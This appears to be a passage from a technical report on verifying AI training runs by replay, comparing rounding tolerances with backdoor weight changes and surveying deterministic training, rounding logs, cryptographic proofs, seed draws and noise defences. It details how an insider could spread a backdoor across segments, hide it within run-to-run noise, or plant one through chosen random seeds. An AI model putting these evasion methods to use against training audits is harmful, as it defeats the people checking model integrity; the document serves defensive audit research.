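A relative change of 1% to weights of length 55.5 is a distance of 0.555, which is 925 times a one-step tolerance of 6 × 10⁻⁴. That tolerance is slightly above the largest error that Suliman and colleagues measured, which was for VGGmini in bfloat16. The table converts the other changes in the same way. The length of 55.5 was measured only for ResNet-20, so the distances for the other three classifiers are illustrations.

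| Change | Outcome | Distance | Multiple of 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-CNN, opinions | backdoor, 97.8% success | 0.15 | 250 |
| Word-LSTM, film reviews | backdoor, 99.2% success | 1.3 | 2,200 |
| ResNet-20 | backdoor, 90.6% success | 2.3 | 3,900 |
| ResNet-56 | backdoor, 99.9% success | 3.1 | 5,200 |
| KTO, 7 billion weights | preference training | at least 0.17 | at least 280 |
| GRPO, 7 billion weights | mathematics training | at least 0.47 | at least 780 |

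None of these changes would pass a check of a single step or of a longer segment. The rough tolerance for 39 steps in bfloat16 was between 0.004 and 0.023, and the weight change for the ResNet-20 backdoor is 100 to 580 times as large. If an insider planted any of the known backdoors in a single edit, an auditor who replayed the segment containing that edit would catch it.

The margin may be much smaller for large language models. If rounding causes the same average error per weight as in VGGmini, the one-step tolerance for a model with 7 billion weights is about 0.02, and the minimum distances for the KTO and GRPO updates are only 8 and 22 times that. The same assumption makes the ResNet-20 backdoor easier to catch, because ResNet-20 has far fewer weights than VGGmini. Its tolerance falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the backdoor's weight change is about 18,000 times as large.

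Segment replay gives less protection if the insider spreads the change over many segments. At a tolerance of 6 × 10⁻⁴ per step, the insider could move the weights a distance of 2.3 in about 3,900 steps in the same direction, or 5% of a 78,200-step run. With the tolerance corrected for ResNet-20's size, this would take about 23% of the run. In FP32 the change would not fit, because the tolerance adds up to only 0.08 over the whole run. As before, these figures ignore the effect of later training on the changes.

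Continuous replay can fail even against a single edit. If honest runs finish 39 apart, as in the earlier example, a backdoor of length 2.3 at right angles to that difference raises the distance only to

√(39² + 2.3²) ≈ 39.07

No auditor could pick out an increase of 0.07 among honest runs that vary by more than that. The same backdoor is thousands of times too large to pass a one-step check, but far too small to detect in a comparison at the end of a noisy run. If an insider places a backdoor through the choice of random seeds, the size of the change doesn't matter, because the auditor's replay uses the same seeds and reproduces the backdoor.

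### Do the changes leave readable traces?

The distance does not capture the pattern of a change, which can reveal what the change does. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and find the directions in which the difference is largest. They then monitor the model in use and flag any input for which its internal activity lines up unusually strongly with one of these directions.

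The tests covered language models with backdoors that switched off their safety training, in nine set-ups. Without needing examples of the trigger, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to inputs with a trigger the first time they appeared, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. On three models that researchers had trained to forget certain topics, it detected between 36% and 95% of the questions about those topics.

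The same approach also revealed broader habits in ordinary commercial models, where the main directions of weight change pointed to training on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It could therefore help detect general changes of behaviour as well as backdoors, although no developer had tried to hide these habits.

The method generally needs the base model for comparison. Without it, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An auditor who replays a training run has a better reference than the base model, because the replay gives the weights that the recipe should have produced. The residual then contains the insider's change and the rounding noise, but not the effects of legitimate training.

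A low-rank change could stand out in a residual even if it were much shorter than the noise. Suppose the noise in each weight of an n × n matrix is independent with standard deviation σ. The total length of the noise is about nσ, but its strongest single direction has a size of only about 2σ√n. For n = 4,096, these are 4,096σ and 128σ, so a rank-1 change with 1/32 of the noise's length would be as strong as the noise's strongest direction.

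Zhong and Raghunathan did not test residuals from a replay. The calculation is also optimistic, because rounding errors are not fully independent and may have strong directions of their own. An insider could also spread a change over many directions. Reinforcement learning updates have nearly full rank, so training can change behaviour without producing a low-rank difference.

Other work finds traces of narrow fine-tuning in a model's internal activity as it runs. Zhang and colleagues compared this activity before and after fine-tuning, and found that it had shifted in similar directions for the training questions and the unrelated test questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports visible traces.

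Signs during training have been less reliable. Earlier researchers reported that an adapter's weights turn sharply in a new direction around the time a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn around step 200 of the first training phase, but not in the later phases. They conclude that these signs don't consistently match the model's behaviour, so an auditor who finds no sharp turn can't rule out a change.

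### No test of a backdoor against a measured replay tolerance

No one appears to have published a test of whether a planted, triggered backdoor fits within the measured tolerance of a replayed training run. Garg and colleagues planted real backdoors, but did not base their limits on the differences between honest replays. Suliman and colleagues measured those differences, but tested false records of the training data. Su and colleagues tested targeted weight changes against measured replay noise, but their changes only had to switch answers that the model narrowly favoured.

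A direct test would use one model, number format and set of chips throughout. Researchers would first measure the error that arises without tampering, then look for the strongest backdoor that fits within the tolerance, both in a single segment and spread over many. They would also check that the trigger still works at the end of training and that ordinary accuracy has not dropped. Without such a test, any estimate has to combine backdoor sizes from some models with rounding errors from others.

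Some of the missing evidence on emergent misalignment would be easy to get. Anyone who has trained a rank-1 adapter can calculate the length of the weight change from a, b and the scaling factor. Repeating the training with tighter and tighter limits on that length would show how short the change can be before the misalignment disappears.

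## Can the tolerance be reduced to zero?

If honest repetitions agree in every bit, the auditor can set δ to zero, and an insider can't hide even a one-bit change to the weights. This also solves the accumulation problem in segment replay. If the initial weights are right and every segment matches exactly, each segment starts from the weights that the recipe would have produced. Replaying the segments is then equivalent to one continuous replay, and the auditor can run them in parallel. But this works only if the auditor checks every segment, because an unchecked segment could contain a change of any size.

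### Using the same hardware and software

The simplest way to get a bitwise match is to copy the trainer's set-up. Suliman and colleagues got exact matches this way for small models, as did Ma and colleagues for a large language model. Srivastava and colleagues also got identical results from repeated runs on the same type of GPU.

Besides the data and the seed, the auditor needs the same software versions, the same number format for every operation, and the same method for each matrix multiplication. A single function can prevent a match. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random-number function used for dropout (switching off randomly chosen parts of a network during training) was not repeatable for long inputs even with the same seed, so they wrote their own.

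The optimiser's state has to match too. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, which together take up twice as much space as the weights. An auditor who starts from a saved checkpoint needs these averages and should check them as strictly as the weights, because altered averages would change later updates.

Large models are harder to reproduce exactly because they train on many GPUs, which repeatedly add their results together. If the auditor divides the work differently, the additions happen in a different order and the rounding changes. The auditor therefore also has to copy the division of work, or at least the order of the additions.

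In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured what determinism costs in speed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, choosing a repeatable method for each operation instead of switching on the general deterministic setting in PyTorch, a widely used training library. The cost grew with the length of the texts:

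| Text length in tokens | Normal time per step | Deterministic time per step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time came from computing gradients for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and communication between the GPUs added almost nothing.

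These measurements cover one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Developers of the largest models often also use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and combine their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method of combining these results inside a server was not repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes. The repeatable alternatives reduced communication speed by 64% or 89%. The researchers estimate that the faster one could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, although the GPUs may avoid much of this delay by computing while they wait. They propose writing a routine with a fixed order of additions, but have not built it.

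Faulty chips can cause a mismatch even if everything else is identical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A training run as large as that of the biggest Llama 3 model takes around 10 million GPU-hours, so it would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors. In a continuous replay, the first error that affects the weights would break the match for the rest of the run. In segment replay, an error breaks the match only in its own segment, which the auditor can repeat on another machine. The mismatch disappears if the error occurred on the auditor's machine, but remains if it occurred on the trainer's. In that case, a single corrupted value can look exactly like a deliberate edit.

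### Recording how the trainer rounded

An auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the trainer. Srivastava and colleagues let the two use different chips by having both compute in a more precise format than the model needs, then round. In their experiments, both computed in the 64-bit format FP64 and rounded each layer's output to FP32. Most disagreements between the chips were in the extra digits, so rounding removed them.

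Rounding didn't remove all of the differences, because two nearly equal results can lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to two decimal places and the trainer's chip computes 1.23499999 while the auditor's computes 1.23500001, the trainer gets 1.23 and the auditor gets 1.24. The two runs then begin to diverge. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer record which way it rounded, so the auditor can round the same way.

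The auditor can't copy every rounding direction the trainer records. If the trainer computes 1.22999999 and the auditor computes 1.23000001, the trainer should round up and the auditor should round down, so that both get 1.23. An auditor who copied the trainer's "up" would get 1.24. The trainer therefore records "up" or "down" only when a result is far enough from the nearest permitted value, and otherwise records "ignore".

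Srivastava and colleagues tested these logs by training ResNet-50 from random weights for 100 epochs and fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pair of the three types of NVIDIA GPU they used (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced exactly the same weights. Without the recorded rounding directions, training in FP64 and rounding to FP32 still produced diverging models. With unoptimised software, the method took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

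The logs are large. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte (3⁵ = 243, and a byte has 256 possible values). After further compression, the log took about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. Over the ResNet-50 run's roughly 78,200 steps, that adds up to 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte. The auditor had to correct only about 25 results per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, less than a millionth of the entries, but nobody can yet reliably predict which entries the auditor will need.

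Once honest runs match exactly, the search through the tree of hashes can settle a dispute. The trainer's top hash fixes all of its checkpoints, so the trainer can't invent new ones during the search. A trainer that refuses to reveal a requested hash fails the audit. The judge can also rule against an auditor who makes a false accusation. The client can appoint several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a trainer whose weights differ from what the recipe produces.

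The log leaves the trainer a little freedom, because the auditor accepts either rounding direction when a result lies very close to a boundary. With 25 such results in a step, a dishonest trainer could choose among 2²⁵, or about 34 million, versions of that step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could only select among these versions, and could not use them to plant an arbitrary backdoor. They also found that differences between GPUs changed the model less than a different order of the training data would. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because the order of the data is normally random, while a dishonest trainer would choose its rounding for a purpose.

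Still, this freedom is far smaller than a tolerance on the weights. Each choice moves one intermediate result by a single FP32 interval, about one part in eight million or less. A choice early in the run could send training towards a different solution, but an insider would usually have to finish the run to learn the result. The auditor should copy a recorded direction only when their own result is also close to the boundary, and should be suspicious of a log that needs many more corrections than an honest one. Srivastava and colleagues do not establish what a trainer could achieve through rounding choices, and have not adapted the method to training on many GPUs.

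### Fixing the order of additions on every chip

The trainer needs no rounding log if all chips add numbers in the same order. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) present RepOps, a library that fixes the order. Most of them work for Gensyn, which is building a network for training models on other people's GPUs. RepOps follows an idea that Microsoft used in its open-source library RepDL in 2023.

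Matrix multiplication shows how it works. If C is the product of the matrices A and B, each entry of C is a sum:

C(i,j) = A(i,1) · B(1,j) + A(i,2) · B(2,j) + … + A(i,K) · B(K,j)

The entries of C don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once in any order. Only the additions within an entry have to follow a fixed order. RepOps does those additions in the same order on every chip, and treats other common operations similarly. It also replaces functions such as exponentials and sines, which different chips may compute slightly differently.

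The cost varied widely between models and chips:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama-1B | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B with an adapter | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Arun and colleagues explain that operations on large matrices slow down less because the matrices have enough separate entries to keep the chip busy. The researchers also put less effort into optimising several operations that DistilBERT uses and Llama doesn't. Even in the best training result in the table, a run takes 1.67 times as long.

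The slowdown would probably be greater for a large developer. RepOps supports only FP32, because chips follow the floating-point standard more consistently in that format, and the comparison was with ordinary FP32 training. Developers who now use 16-bit formats would also lose the speed of their Tensor Cores, which can be at least ten times as fast as a GPU's general-purpose units for some calculations. The current version runs on only one GPU at a time. Both limits are serious for frontier training, although Arun and colleagues expect that the same principle could extend to many GPUs.

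The rounding-log method has been criticised for assuming that all differences between chips stay in the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee for an untested chip. Fixed-order arithmetic doesn't need this assumption and leaves the trainer no rounding choices, but the rounding-log method took less time in the published tests.

Verde also makes disputes cheaper to settle. The parties first compare hashes of a few checkpoints, then repeat only the stretch where they disagree and save more checkpoints within it. If each round uses 20 checkpoints, four rounds are enough to find one step among 78,200. The total amount of training that the parties have to repeat is at most

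1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19 ≈ 5.3%

of the original run. They then compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. At the first operation where they disagree, a referee checks whether both used the right inputs and, if necessary, computes that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

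The hashes cover the optimiser's running averages and the training data as well as the weights, so tampering with the averages changes the hash even if the weights at a checkpoint stay the same. But Verde's guarantee requires at least one honest party to run the whole computation. If the insider controls every copy, all the hashes agree and the referee has nothing to investigate.

### Reproducing the trainer's chip in software

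Hawkeye, the system that Badash and colleagues built, lets the trainer work as usual. The auditor only needs to know which type of GPU the trainer used, and then imitates that GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

To find out how the Tensor Cores round, Badash and colleagues gave them small matrices whose products depended on the chip's internal design. For example, they made two large numbers cancel and added a tiny third one. They could tell how many digits the chip kept by checking whether the tiny number remained in the result. Other tests revealed the order of additions and whether the chip rounded to the nearest value or cut off the extra digits.

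They found that chips of the Ampere generation, such as the A100, add the first eight products to the running total, then add the next eight to the result. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all sixteen products and the running total together, and keep one more bit. Both cut off extra digits. The order of addition never depended on the numbers being added, so the differences between these chips look random but come from fixed rules that a program can follow.

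The simulator matched the hardware in every bit across 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA chips and formats including FP16, bfloat16 and the 8-bit FP8. The simulator also reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, taking between 41 and 53 seconds for each on an Apple M4 Pro processor.

Badash and colleagues say that a slow simulation is tolerable because the auditor only has to run it once. That is reasonable for a single disputed operation, but not for a whole frontier training run. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, and training the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. At 50 seconds per multiplication, a single M4 Pro would need more than 400 million years to simulate that training run. A version that runs on GPUs would be much faster, but Badash and colleagues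 have not built one.

A full replay also needs more than matrix multiplication. The simulator doesn't yet cover attention or convolutions, the main operation in most image classifiers, and Badash and colleagues have not connected it to a complete model. They called the Tensor Cores from their own programs in their tests, so an auditor would still have to find out how the trainer's software splits a large matrix product into smaller ones and combines the results. They leave multi-GPU training and other manufacturers' chips to future work.

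For now, Hawkeye may be most useful to a judge. After a search like Verde's has narrowed a dispute to one matrix multiplication, the judge could compute that product on an ordinary processor, without a GPU like the trainer's. This would also give the judge an independent check on the trainer's software.

### Proving the computation with cryptography

A cryptographic proof would let the auditor check training without repeating it. The trainer publishes short fingerprints, or commitments, of the weights and the data so that it can't change them later. It then expresses the computation as a long list of equations and produces a short proof that its numbers satisfy them. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns that the equations hold without seeing the weights or the data, which could matter to a developer that refuses to hand them to outsiders.

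Such proofs usually take seconds or less to check, but producing them takes a huge amount of computation. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of adapter fine-tuning for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a month of training would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

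Proving that all the weights were trained correctly is harder still. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every gradient computation in the training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. They cite a proof system that needs about 15 minutes for each step of training VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 78,200 steps would take over two years to prove.

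The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured also cover a slightly different computation from the one that produced the original weights on the GPU. Their equations use whole numbers, so the trainer first has to convert the model from floating-point numbers. If the trainer releases the original weights, somebody still has to set a tolerance for how far they may differ from the converted ones.

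Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a test result instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves how the model scores on them. Because the trainer commits first, it can't adjust the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights. A model with a backdoor passes as long as none of the auditor's inputs contains the trigger.

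### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of frontier training are possible if the trainer doesn't have to prove everything. Under their plan, the trainer commits to the data, initial weights and training procedure in advance. During training, it publishes fingerprints of six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, while a device the auditor trusts records fingerprints of the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks steps at random. The trainer repeats them and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct.

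The equations in this plan describe the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding, so the proof needs no tolerance. The trainer therefore has to reproduce exactly the values it committed to, which requires deterministic training. Determinism accounts for most of the estimated 2% to 10% increase in training cost.

For the largest Llama 3 model, they estimate that proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Their suggested set of checks for a run of 100,000 steps includes ten full steps and thousands of smaller checks. It would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. They calculated these figures for a system that doesn't exist yet, and expect a working prototype to take about three years.

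The low price depends on sampling. For most matrix products the auditor checks 4,605 entries, which is enough to catch a deviation that affects at least 1% of them almost every time:

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Random checks are much less likely to catch a small edit. A 16,384 by 16,384 matrix has about 268 million entries. If an insider changes 1,000 of them, 4,605 random checks have a 1.7% chance of finding a changed entry. The auditor also has to pick the right step, and checking ten full steps in a run of 100,000 gives a 0.01% chance of including any particular step. The smaller checks improve the odds only slightly, because each covers one operation or a few layers.

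The plan is designed mainly to verify large facts about a run, such as how much computing power it used. A developer who secretly trains for longer or on much more data departs from the declaration in many places and is easy to catch. To catch a single edit with certainty, the auditor would need to replay every step exactly. This would be possible because the plan requires training to be deterministic, but the auditor would have to repeat the whole run and see the data and weights.

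Nobody has yet produced a proof of this kind for the gradient computation of even a million-parameter language model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan. The plan doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their parts and include many of today's largest models. The recording device can't record traffic between GPUs inside the same server. The proof would also fail at any checked entry that a faulty chip had corrupted.

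### Tampering inside the declared recipe

An exact match proves that the trainer followed the recipe, but if the recipe is malicious, the replay reproduces the backdoor. An insider could poison the data or alter the settings, for instance by giving certain training examples more weight or skipping a filter that should have removed them.

An auditor who copies the trainer's software to get a bitwise match also copies any tampering inside it. If an insider has altered the data-loading library so that it changes certain examples before training, both parties will train on the changed examples and get the same weights. The auditor can reduce this risk by building the software independently from inspected source code, then checking that it gives the same results.

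The random numbers are harder to inspect because there is no correct value to compare them with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some simple networks, someone who controls only the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Their main example is a classifier with two possible answers, −1 and 1. It passes an input x through one layer of random features and adds up the results:

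answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The training program draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each feature counts.

A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a different distribution, which looks random but contains a hidden pattern linked to a secret list of numbers. When somebody adds this list to an input, nearly every cosine changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works for any input and any method of learning the weights wᵢ, so the trainer can do the rest of the training honestly.

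The change to the input can be small. For an input with d numbers, the theorem lets the trainer change about d^ε of them, where ε can be any positive constant. If d is 10,000 and ε is ¼, the trainer changes about ten numbers.

Even with the finished weights, the training data and the random numbers, the auditor may be unable to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test for distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, and they base new encryption methods on them. The result therefore depends on an unproven assumption, but much of modern cryptography also relies on it.

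Proof-of-learning applies a statistical test to the initial weights. For this type of classifier, the tampered numbers would pass that test and any other efficient test. A replay that starts from them would then match the original run exactly.

### How far the result reaches

The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer whose random features stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different hardness assumption. Modern networks start from random weights too, but training changes all of them, which might destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

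The paper also describes a backdoor that does survive further training and can be added to any classifier. Its trigger is a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The method adds parts to the network to check the signature. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't find the backdoor, but an auditor who replays the declared training would get a network without those parts.

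The hidden-pattern backdoor also has a practical weakness. Its secret list is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the list and use the backdoor themselves.

Having the trainer supply only a seed, instead of the random numbers, also makes one form of tampering much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction requires the trainer to choose the numbers freely. If the recipe instead names a standard public generator and a short seed, the trainer can use only sequences that the generator produces. For a network with many random features, a seed whose sequence contains the hidden pattern is very unlikely to exist. An auditor should therefore generate the initial weights from the seed instead of accepting them as a file. A hash of that file would show that nobody changed the weights later, but not that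 they were random in the first place.

The insider could still train with many seeds and keep the run that happens to have the property they want. If one seed in a thousand gives that property, they need a thousand complete runs on average. That is infeasible for a frontier model but may be easy for a short fine-tuning run on a small model.

### Drawing the seeds together

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The first remedy requires the developer to trust the auditor not to tamper, so generating the numbers jointly is safer when neither side fully trusts the other.

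Two parties can make a joint draw with hashes. The trainer picks a long random number A and publishes its hash. The auditor then publishes a random number B, and the trainer reveals A. Both check A against the hash and calculate

seed = (A + B) mod 2²⁵⁶

The trainer and the auditor add their numbers, A and B, and keep the last 256 binary digits as the seed. If either party chose its number uniformly at random, without knowing the other's, every seed is equally likely. The trainer can't change A after seeing B, and the auditor doesn't know A when choosing B.

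The trainer learns the seed slightly before the auditor does, and could refuse to reveal A if it dislikes the result. The auditor should treat a refusal as a failed audit, or at least record it, because a trainer who can cancel and repeat the draw can again choose among seeds. The record should also include every training run that the developer abandons and restarts, because each restart with a new seed gives the insider another chance.

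The trainer should commit to the data, software and settings before the seed is drawn, because an insider who already knows the seed could choose poisoned examples to suit it. The seed should then determine every random choice in the run, including the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout. A public record of the draw, including the commitments and both numbers, would also let later auditors confirm that neither party picked the seed alone.

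## What can an auditor do if some tolerance must remain?

An auditor who cannot get a bitwise match has to accept small differences, but can make them less useful to an insider. The auditor can examine all the differences together, release their own copy of the model instead of the trainer's, or add random noise to the finished weights. They can also look for signs of tampering in the training record and in the model's behaviour.

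### Adding up the residuals

The auditor can sum the residuals as vectors over a segment replay. Small changes in the same direction add up, while independent rounding errors mostly cancel.

Suppose the auditor replays all 78,200 steps of a training run for VGGmini, the photograph classifier with 5.7 million weights. If each honest error has a length of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the errors are independent, their sum has a length R of about 0.17. Let D be the length of the insider's changes added together. The two parts are almost at right angles, so the total S satisfies

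‖S‖² ≈ R² + D²

The auditor then has to decide whether S is too long to be rounding error. *DiFR* (2025) treats checking a language model's answers as a similar statistical test, which asks whether a discrepancy is due to harmless numerical noise or a departure from the declared settings.

With so many weights, chance has little effect on the length of S. If the errors in the d weights are independent and have the same known variance, the standard deviation of the honest squared length is R² · √(2/d), or about 0.06% of R². An auditor who allows three standard deviations can detect a shift when

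D > R · √(3 · √(2/d)) ≈ 0.04R ≈ 0.007

A real auditor would not know R so precisely. If their estimate of R might be 5% too low, the honest squared length could be 10% larger than expected, and D would have to exceed about 0.3R, or 0.05, to be detected. That is still hundreds of times smaller than the total of 26 to 47 that an insider could reach under a one-step tolerance alone. To keep D below 0.05, the insider would have to make each change about a thousandth as long as the rounding error that hides it.

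The auditor can also test for tampering without knowing R. They split the steps into two random halves, add up the residuals in each half, and multiply the two sums entry by entry. If the honest errors are independent, these products add up to roughly zero. A steady targeted change appears in both halves and raises the total to about D²/4. By the same three-standard-deviation rule, the auditor can detect a shift of about 0.05R. They should draw the halves after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, so that an insider can't make the changes in the two halves cancel.

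All these limits come from a simple model of rounding noise, not from tests on real replays. The model's weakest assumption is that honest errors have no preferred direction, because the chip differences that Badash and colleagues found follow fixed rules. If the trainer's chip cuts off more digits than the auditor's, some of the errors could point the same way at every step. A constant part of only 0.1% of each residual would add up to about 0.05 over the run, enough to make an honest trainer look suspicious.

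Replaying the steps on several other types of chip would show how much of this bias comes from the auditor's hardware. It would not reveal the bias of the trainer's chip, which appears in every comparison, just as a deliberate edit would. To tell that bias from an edit, the auditor needs the trainer's type of chip or an exact simulation of it, and with either they may be able to get a bitwise match anyway.

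Errors in different weights may also be correlated. If they behave like only 5,000 independent numbers, the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.04R to about 0.25R, even when the auditor knows R exactly. The size of the noise can change during training, so the auditor should calibrate it separately for early and late steps.

An insider could make a change early and reverse it later, so that it influenced training but cancelled out of the total. To catch this, the auditor can also add up the residuals over shorter stretches. Over 1,000 steps, the sum from an honest run would have a length of about 0.019, and a shift of 0.006 would be detectable if the auditor knew the noise to within 5%.

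If the auditor replays only a random tenth of the steps, the smallest evenly spread change they can detect over the whole run rises from about 0.05 to 0.17, and they have a 90% chance of missing a single large edit.

The closest published method, from *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), also tracks accepted differences across a run. It is for differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single record has much influence on the model. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out. Untrusted GPUs compute the gradients, and a protected part of an ordinary processor repeats a random sample of the work. The processor classes each checked result as normal, ambiguous or unacceptable, and records the tolerated discrepancies in ledgers with fixed limits. With high probability, this limits the total deviation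 that can pass.

A ledger of sizes would stop the unlimited accumulation that a separate tolerance for each step allows. But if it counted every honest error in full, its limit would have to be far higher than 0.17, because the lengths of the errors add up to 47 over 78,200 steps, even though the errors themselves nearly cancel.

### Releasing the auditor's copy

After a continuous replay, the auditor has a complete model they trained from the initial weights. Releasing that model instead of the trainer's excludes any change, whatever its size, that an insider made to the trainer's weights outside the recipe. This works even if honest runs finish 39 apart and comparing the final weights reveals almost nothing. Poisoned data, malicious seeds and tampered software can still affect the released model, because the auditor used them too.

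Segment replay doesn't give the same protection, because the auditor's last segment starts from a checkpoint that already contains the changes accepted in earlier segments. In the earlier example with 2,005 segments of 39 steps, an insider could add changes with a total length of 7.5. Releasing the auditor's final copy would remove only the last segment's change, which has a length of 0.0037.

The auditor may not be able to repair the model by subtracting the sum of all the residuals from the final weights, because later training may already have undone most of the insider's changes. In one earlier example, the changes added up to 46.9, but only 0.06 remained at the end. Subtracting 46.9 would move the weights far in the opposite direction and probably ruin the model.

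Removing each change before the next segment begins would be better. If the audit takes place during training, the trainer can load the auditor's weights after each comparison and continue from there. Honest errors and edits then can't build up, so the auditor can use a one-segment tolerance throughout. This requires about as much extra computation as a continuous replay, and the trainer may have to wait for the auditor. Ma and colleagues used a similar procedure in their study of faulty chips.

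Whoever releases the auditor's copy has to trust the auditor. A dishonest employee at the auditor could plant a backdoor in the same way as one at the trainer, and the trainer's check of the auditor's work would also need a tolerance. Five independent auditors could each publish a hash of their weights before a joint random draw decides which copy to release. If one auditor is dishonest, its copy has a 20% chance of being chosen.

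The released copy also needs its own safety tests, because the trainer's test results don't necessarily carry over to another honest run. Any later fine-tuning or conversion to another number format needs its own audit.

The trusted copy could also stay inside protected hardware. In Ge and colleagues' system, the protected part of the processor keeps the weights and the optimiser's state and applies every update. An insider can't edit the weights directly, but the GPUs can still send false gradients. Training language models with the system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training, while running everything in the protected part took eight to nine times as long.

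Ge and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by sending false gradients in a small share of steps. Up to about 50 false steps per run brought little or no improvement in accuracy and no measurable extra privacy leak. These tests measured a company's attempts to recover accuracy lost to the noise, so they provide little evidence about backdoors. The researchers don't claim to have covered every possible attack.

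### Adding random noise to the weights

If the auditor adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to every weight before release, the bound given earlier limits how far an insider's change Δ can alter the probability of any behaviour:

2 · Φ(‖Δ‖/2σ) − 1

The noisy weights follow one of two bell curves along the direction of Δ, depending on whether the insider made the change. The curves' centres are ‖Δ‖ apart, and the formula gives the largest difference between the probabilities that the two curves assign to the same event. The change does not affect the distribution of the noisy weights in any direction perpendicular to Δ.

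If σ is ten times the length of the change, the limit is 4 percentage points. It applies to every behaviour, including the response to a trigger that the auditor has never seen. But because the auditor doesn't know which direction the insider chose, they have to add noise in all of them. The total length of the noise is about σ√d, which makes it 24,000 times as long as the change for VGGmini:

| Change that the noise has to cover | Length of the change | Noise per weight | Total length of the noise |
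|---|---|---|---|
| One-step tolerance | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 14 |
| Limit from adding up residuals | 0.054 | 0.54 | 1,300 |
| Continuous replay, errors not amplified | 0.17 | 1.7 | 4,100 |
| Full tolerance used at every step | 46.9 | 469 | 1.1 million |

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, added such noise to ResNet-18, an image classifier. At 0.01 per weight, its accuracy fell to 67%. The same type of network was 95.3% accurate in their main tests without noise. The 0.006 in the first row of the table might do less damage, but the amounts in the other rows would almost certainly make an ordinary network useless.

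Göring and colleagues found that the final layer was the most fragile. When they replaced it with a simple rule that compared each picture's internal representation with those of labelled pictures, accuracy at the same noise level was 84%. An auditor who adds noise might therefore lose less accuracy by fitting a new final layer afterwards.

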